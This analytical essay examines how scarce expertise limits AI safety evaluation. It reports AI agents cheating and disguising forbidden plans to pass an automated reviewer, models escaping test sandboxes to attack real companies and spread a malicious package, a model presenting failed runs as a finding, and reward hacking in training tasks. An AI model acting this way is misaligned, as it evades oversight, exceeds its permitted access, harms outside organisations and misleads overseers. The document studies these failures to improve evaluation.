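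The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea and never saw its results, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem and learned from the scores. The best of many attempts also tends to look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation typically moved a score by two percentage points, the top score would be about five points too high. The hidden benchmark reduces this concern but doesn't make the contest equal. A fairer test would let the researchers run and revise their own experiments with coding agents.

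The agents were also cheaper, at about $4 an hour each in model fees, while the team paid its human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding processors, compared with $1,200 for one person to work on one idea for eight hours.

The team started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own directions in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. This is perhaps the most surprising result, since employers think of setting research direction as senior work. On problems like these, an experienced researcher's suggestion of where to start seems to add little. But people had already done other work that requires experience: they had chosen the problems, built and checked the benchmarks, decided which side effects were unacceptable, and hidden one test from the agents.

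The precautions proved necessary. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most cases the agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the automated reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported method. An agent that hid its cheating better might have been caught only by a human expert, or not at all.

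In an early follow-up, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The scores are close, given that the data had only about 2,400 examples. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit, which covers ten problems and can't detect failures that nobody has thought to include.

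### Breaking into a simulated company

Software can also check whether an attack on a network has succeeded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network. Its builders had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research in the process. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

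AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. Still, progress has been extremely fast, as a model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network only in April 2026.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, less than the median American information security analyst earns in three hours. At that price, an organisation could test its network every week instead of once a year. It would need fewer people to run each test but more to fix the problems found. It would also need someone to decide what the agent may attack and to notice mistakes in the setup, such as the extra access in AISI's experiment.

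### Work without an answer key

AI systems do much worse when success depends on someone's judgement. For its best-known measure, METR records how long people take to do a task and then checks whether a model can do it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's testing to longer, more open-ended work. In one task, METR's researchers marked models' designs for new evaluations of AI systems. They considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

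This bears directly on the shortage because designing evaluations is the job of METR's researchers. But according to the same account, newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can pass that bar without being one METR would use, so models may be closer to useful work than the zero suggests.

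How strong the finding is also depends on how many designs the staff marked. If they had marked 20 and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent. That rate could be worthwhile if an expert could reject the bad designs quickly, but not if each design took half a day to assess.

METR had seen a similar contrast in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. METR (2026) reported that the model completed some difficult software tasks that no public model had managed. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and information mattered. METR also couldn't establish the limits of the model's abilities with the 38 software tasks it used, and said it would need to develop more hard ones. More capable models can therefore increase the demand for testers, because existing tests become too easy.

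Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, including planning research, analysing data and designing graphics (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Its graders judged the results by the standards it sets for employees, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it.

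An AI system with a high average score can still fail a task. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them too little text, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who checked only whether the code ran and the report was clear would have missed the problem, but an experienced researcher would probably have wondered why so many answers were blank.

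Epoch's next round tested newer models. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), none of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, so an organisation can't simply rely on another model to check the work.

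The best average rose by 17 points between the two reports, published less than a month apart. If the tasks and marking stayed the same, that is a large improvement. Epoch had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Epoch studies trends in AI rather than alignment, but planning an experiment and interpreting its results are much the same in both fields.

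### Fewer hands or more supervision

These results suggest that demand for junior staff will fall first in work that has written instructions and automatic scoring. An alignment organisation no longer needs a new graduate to try 50 variants of a training method, and a security company needs fewer people to run standard attacks. This fits what hiring managers told MATS, that automation was raising the bar for juniors. Newcomers who can notice a suspicious result may still be very useful, but employers cannot easily identify them from a CV.

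How AI agents affect the demand for senior staff largely depends on whether they need more or less senior time than junior researchers do. Suppose an organisation has 300 hours of senior time a month and each project takes 20, so it can run 15 projects. Of those 20 hours, 8 are spent choosing the question and interpreting the results, and 12 supervising juniors. The table shows how this changes if agents replace the juniors.

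| Senior hours spent checking agents, per project | Total senior hours per project | Projects a month |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 21 |
| 12 | 20 | 15 |
| 18 | 26 | 11 |

The numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. In the last case the organisation would be worse off even if the agents were free, because the senior researchers would spend their time looking for errors like GPT-6 Astra's. Automatic scores make the first case more likely. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people could ignore nearly all of the 1,601 methods and examine only those that had done well on several tests.

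An organisation can get more out of agents by turning vague problems into measurable ones. Someone who can build a reliable test for deception may enable thousands of automated experiments, so demand for that skill should rise as agents get cheaper. That person also becomes a more serious bottleneck, because agents will optimise a model for a bad test as efficiently as for a good one. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare failures have no benchmark for agents to work on, and that some may appear only in tasks lasting days, which makes each experiment slow and expensive.

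Senior researchers' advantage could also be temporary. Models have moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in about a year, and the agents in Chen and colleagues' study gained nothing from experienced researchers' suggestions. If models learn to judge research as well as they now write code, the shortage of senior people could ease faster than any fellowship could train more of them. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-check tasks will remain difficult to establish, so employers may not know when models can judge research that well. An employer could then get bad research that looks good by trusting the agents too early, or keep competing for people it no longer needs by waiting too long.

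## What scarce expertise does to the quality of safety work

An organisation that can't find enough experts may turn work away, do it faster, give it to less experienced people or rely on the staff of the company it is checking. Any of these could make safety work worse. But published accounts of failed tests rarely include the number of testers or how much time they had, so most claims that scarcity lowers quality are inferences.

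### Tests that nobody has time to run

METR is the clearest case. Its president has said that it turns down opportunities because it lacks staff. In a 2026 advert for someone to run its evaluations, it wrote that many of its ambitious plans require the capacity to run "many more evaluations than we have run historically". It was building a successor to its best-known measure, whose range the newest models had almost exceeded, and had just spent three months on an industry-wide risk assessment.

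METR blames limited capacity for the requests it declined, though capacity depends on software and computing as well as expertise. It has not published a list of those requests. Declining them did little harm if another evaluator took them on, but if nobody did, some models may have reached the public with weaknesses that a few weeks' work would have found.

A bigger team helps most if it tests more kinds of situation rather than repeating the same tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in only one of 50 kinds of situation. A team with time to try ten kinds, chosen at random, has a 20 percent chance of including that one, and a team with time for 20 has a 40 percent chance. If neither team has thought of that kind of situation, both will miss it however many tests they run.

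Tests can be too shallow as well as too few. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), an account by the safety organisation FAR.AI of an event it held in July, reports that FAR.AI's red team now rarely finds complete jailbreaks in leading companies' models, but often gets through every layer of protection except one. A team that checked only whether an attack succeeded would pass such a model, even though one new technique could defeat it.

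Noam Brown of OpenAI gave the workshop an example in which money mattered more than staff. GPT-5.5 scored 82 percent on a cybersecurity test, and its predecessor scored 79 percent. The improvement looked small because the older model had used more thinking time. Once Brown allowed for that, the gap was large. He recommends testing each model with several amounts of thinking time and extrapolating. This requires a large computing budget and someone who knows that a single score can mislead, but not necessarily more staff.

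### Reviewers who can't keep up

Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide decide which AI safety projects receive grants, and they reportedly leave good proposals unexamined. The May 2026 review of hiring evidence directly attributes this to a lack of capacity. Funders find grantmaking posts hard to fill and often give them to people with little professional experience.

How much this matters depends on how well grantmakers choose which proposals to study. Suppose they receive 1,000 proposals, of which 100 deserve funding, and have time to study 300. If they chose the 300 at random, they would miss about 70 of the good ones. If they chose them after a quick first reading and included 80 of the good ones, they would miss 20.

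Nobody seems to have measured what share of unexamined proposals deserve a grant. A funder could estimate it by drawing 50 of them at random and reviewing them properly. If five deserved a grant, the share among all unexamined proposals would probably be between 4 and 21 percent.

Anthropic has described a similar problem internally. Its models learn partly by attempting many practice tasks and receiving rewards for success. If a model can get the reward by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing these tasks faster than it could vet them and filter out or fix the flawed ones. Software flagged suspicious tasks, but a person had to decide each case. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in training for longer.

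In April Anthropic froze changes to the tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10 percent of the tasks in use. To test the effects of such flaws, it later trained a model on 80 tasks that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Anthropic suspects that the flaws it failed to remove from its real training contributed to the incidents it disclosed that summer.

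This is the closest thing to a documented case of too little review capacity making a model less safe, but Anthropic blames its own pace and messy code and does not report trouble finding qualified reviewers. Suppose a company makes 1,000 tasks a week, software flags 100 of them, and each reviewer can settle 20. Five reviewers are enough. If the company doubles production, it needs ten reviewers, or its backlog will grow by 100 tasks a week. It can hire five more people or go back to making 1,000 tasks. Anthropic's freeze was a temporary version of the second option.

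In academic work, thin review may have little to do with staffing. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. With so few papers sampled, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 percent. The measure is also harsh, because replication attempts usually come after publication, too late for the original paper to cite them. Navaie treats the problem as one of research norms. More researchers would not necessarily help, since they would also write more papers that need checking.

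Poor supervision of juniors could plausibly harm safety work, but there is very little direct evidence that it does. Employers told MATS that mentors are scarce, but no published account seems to trace a flawed evaluation to a junior whom nobody had time to supervise, and an organisation would have little reason to publish one. Replacing juniors with AI agents could make sabotage harder to notice. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI pointed out in Seoul that people who work on the details of research may notice sabotage, and that automation could remove them.

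### Anthropic's misconfigured cybersecurity tests

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside partner that built the tests, had noticed.

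In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. Two of the three affected organisations had not detected anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

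Anthropic's July account blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and does not mention staffing. It lists several precautions that might have helped:

- confirming before the test that every route to the internet was closed
- monitoring the runs as they happened
- reading more of the transcripts or network logs
- telling the model which systems it was allowed to attack.

The first and last of these don't need rare expertise. A competent network engineer could probably have found the open connection quickly. An overworked team is more likely to skip this check, but so is a well-staffed team that assumes its partner has done it.

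From April, Anthropic had also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers had switched from model training to safeguards and security. By its own account, this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those in outside partners' environments. The extra staff therefore did not prevent the incidents.

In September Anthropic published a longer assessment and disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent for its first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agent missed some runs with internet access. Staff found them while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic found no other cases as serious. At five minutes each, one person would have needed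 about 380 years of full-time work to review those 9.2 million. Hiring could not have replaced the software, though a few more experts might have noticed sooner that the first search was incomplete.

The assessment also changed Anthropic's view of the original incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had taken some comfort from an internal research model that stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Over the next six weeks, researchers restarted the models from different points in the transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. The research model continued its attack in most of these reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Mythos 5 continued even when the researchers made it clearer that it was not in a simulation, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

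Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning and recklessness. This is good evidence that expert time can change the conclusion of a safety investigation. It is weaker evidence of a shortage, because Anthropic blames its earlier conclusion on its hurry to disclose and its reliance on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

The assessment's discussion of causes covers the configuration error, gaps in testing and choices made in training, but not a shortage of people. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5. The software running the exercise was designed to actively provoke bad behaviour, which makes the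 rates higher. Still, with a rate near 82 percent, anyone who had thought of the test would probably have found the problem within a few runs.

### When models outscore their examiners

Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, which studies biological risks, described a different limit on expertise at the Seoul workshop. Experts write and mark the standard biology tests, but the newest models now match or beat experts on many of those tests. The answer key records what experts generally agree on, and a model may predict that agreement better than any one expert can.

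Suppose 11 biologists each get 70 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority answer will be right about 92 percent of the time. A model that always gives the majority answer will therefore outscore every biologist on the panel, even if it has no information beyond what the panel has as a whole.

Hiring another equally skilled biologist would not fix the test, and harder questions don't help where experts have yet to agree on the answers. SecureBio instead gives models the set-up of a real but unpublished experiment and compares their predictions with the result. Biologists still have to run the experiments and judge whether they are relevant to a threat, but they no longer have to outscore the model. Nedungadi did not present the problem as a staffing shortage, and the problem would exist even if qualified biologists were plentiful.

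### Moving experts out of AI companies

Evaluators can relieve their own shortage by recruiting from the companies they evaluate. Benton (2026) announced in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he would soon join METR. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported his departure and that of Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind for independent safety research. Such moves add no expertise to the field as a whole, and the company may have to replace the person it lost.

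Researchers who leave leading AI companies could still improve safety work. Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety, and that political support for slowing down is unlikely while outsiders can't see what happens inside. Good researchers whose managers overrule them may achieve more in an organisation that publishes its findings. They also know where a company's weak points are likely to be. But a former employee may have friends, shares or confidentiality obligations that make it harder to criticise the company.

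People in the field disagree about how much expertise METR has taken from other safety work. After the METR employee counted only two or three colleagues with previous full-time technical safety jobs, a critic named 14 staff members who had been part of the field. The employee replied that some of them had been students, grantmakers or part-time contractors, but conceded that an earlier wording of the claim was overstated.

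The two were partly counting different things. Whether METR adds to the supply depends on what each person would have done otherwise. A student who would have joined another safety group is a loss to that group, even if the student had no previous job, while an experienced researcher who was about to leave the field is a gain.

The METR employee also named 30 people at Anthropic who had worked on safety for years at other companies, universities or non-profits, and expected about two of the names to be wrong. The employee has an interest in that comparison, but another participant in the discussion agreed that Anthropic had taken far more technical researchers from other organisations than METR had. Evaluators are therefore short of experts partly because some work at AI companies instead. Moving some of them back could make evaluators less dependent on company staff, but it would not reduce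 the total shortage.

### What hiring can't fix

Evaluators need access to models as well as enough staff to test them, and AISI can't legally compel companies to share their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House asked companies in September to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, and extra staff couldn't have tested the withheld models in the meantime. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff, which they call its most critical asset, so they treat access and staffing as separate problems.

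When METR's work with companies still consisted mostly of informal pilots, someone at METR wrote that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. That may be changing. In October 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported a much closer arrangement, which also raised questions about METR's independence. As companies open up, staff shortages become more likely to replace access as the main limit on evaluators' work.

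METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a review depends on its terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions, but a company with that right could suppress a finding no matter how many people had worked on it.

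In an earlier review, for which Anthropic supplied extra non-public material, METR (2026) judged that the company had not adequately supported one of its main conclusions, that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. A small organisation can evidently find serious weaknesses in a company's argument if it has enough information.

Short testing windows are harder to separate from staffing, because more people can do some of the work at the same time. Suppose an evaluation involves w days of work that people can share and s days of steps that have to happen one after another, such as running an experiment before designing the next. With n people it takes

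s + w / n days

The table uses invented values of s = 5 and w = 60.

| Testing window | People needed |
|---|---|
| 15 days | 6 |
| 10 days | 12 |
| 7 days | 30 |
| 5 days | No number is enough |

Thirty people is nearly everyone at METR. In this example, an evaluator with a seven-day window would not need to find another 18 people if it had three more days. A company that gives evaluators little time can therefore create what looks like a shortage of evaluators. The formula also overstates how much large teams can do, because it ignores the time people spend coordinating.

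Commercial pressure can affect decisions even when the right experts are present. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that rewarded it for stopping at a legitimate obstacle and one without. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake.

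More alignment researchers might have built better tests in time, and those tests might have shown that the difference was real. But Anthropic had some evidence of a problem and chose the more usable model. More researchers would have helped only if they had produced stronger evidence or had the authority to insist on caution when the evidence was weak.

### What security breaches show about understaffing

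It should be easier to tell whether understaffing does harm in cybersecurity than in AI safety, because cybersecurity has far more employers and failures that can be measured. Yet much of the evidence, including ISC2's surveys, is staff opinion. Security staff see near misses that outsiders never hear about, but many also want bigger teams, and none can observe how their organisation would have done with more people.

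ISC2's 2024 survey also linked skills gaps to reported breaches, with rates of 22 percent at organisations with serious gaps and 17 percent overall. The overall figure includes the organisations with gaps, which makes the difference look smaller than it is. If 44 percent of those who answered had such gaps, as in the survey as a whole, the rate among the others was

(17 − 0.44 × 22) / 0.56 ≈ 13 percent

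The difference between 22 and 13 percent is substantial, but the size of the organisations could account for it. In an invented example, half of organisations are large, and each year 28 percent of large organisations and 7 percent of small ones have a breach, regardless of their staff's skills. If 64 percent of the large ones and 24 percent of the small ones report skills gaps, the breach rate will be 22 percent among organisations with gaps and 14 percent among the rest, even though closing the gaps would prevent no breaches. Size alone could produce this difference only if it strongly affected both breaches and reported gaps, but the kind of business and the age of its computer systems may also contribute.

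Undetected breaches could hide a real effect of understaffing. Suppose 26 percent of understaffed organisations suffer a breach and half of those notice it, while 15 percent of well-staffed organisations suffer one and nearly 90 percent of those notice it. About 13 percent of each group will report a breach, even though understaffing nearly doubles the risk.

A better study would follow the same organisations for several years and use staffing changes made for reasons unrelated to security. For example, a parent company might freeze hiring at all its subsidiaries because sales fell. Researchers could compare breaches before and after the freeze with those at similar firms that kept hiring, though they would need to check that the parent had not also cut security software. Outside investigators would also need to look for breaches in the same way at every firm.

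### An experiment with planted errors

AI safety has too few organisations for a study like that, but researchers could measure part of the effect directly. They could prepare a complete evaluation of a model, including its instructions, test environment, transcripts and draft report, and plant ten errors in it. They could draw several from recent cases: an open route to the internet, a fictional target with a real company's name, a task with no permitted solution, too little thinking time, and blank answers reported as a finding. Reviewers would work on an isolated copy so the errors could do no harm.

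The organisers can't assign experience at random, but they can randomly assign how much time and help each reviewer gets. Some reviewers at each level, senior and junior, would get four hours and others 12, and half the juniors would also get an hour with a senior researcher. If juniors with 12 hours found as many serious errors as seniors with four, employers could make up for some missing expertise with more junior staff. If juniors never found certain errors, even with 12 hours, more junior staff would not help with those. Comparing juniors with and without supervision would show how much an hour of a senior researcher's time improves their reviews.

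Some reviewers should receive a copy with no planted errors, because a reviewer who flags everything will find every error but waste the team's time. Judges who don't know who wrote each review should score both the errors found and the false alarms, and give more weight to errors that could hurt someone or reverse the evaluation's conclusion.

The study would be feasible but not small. If juniors find 50 percent of the errors and seniors 70 percent, detecting the difference reliably would take about 93 chances to find an error in each group, assuming the chances were independent. They aren't, because a careful reviewer will tend to find several. With m errors per reviewer and a correlation of r between one person's results, the required number rises by a factor of

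1 + (m − 1) × r

With ten errors per reviewer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so each group needs 260 chances, or 26 reviewers. Comparing the time limits with the same precision would take more reviewers. Recruiting 26 senior reviewers could be difficult in a field whose employers already say they have too few, so several organisations would probably have to share the work.

Reviewers who know about the planted errors will also search harder than usual. Organisations could ask staff to agree in advance to occasional hidden errors in routine reviews, then remove the errors before anyone acts on the results. This would show more realistically what busy people miss.

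Planted errors can't measure whether reviewers would think of an untried test, and failing to think of one was part of what went wrong at Anthropic. To measure this, the organisers could describe a model and a planned evaluation, ask each reviewer what else to test, and check whether the answers included the conditions that later caused a real failure. Reviewers would already know about published incidents, so companies would have to supply unpublished ones. Anthropic probably has some, since its searches also found misconfigurations in its own test environments that models had used without harming any outside system.
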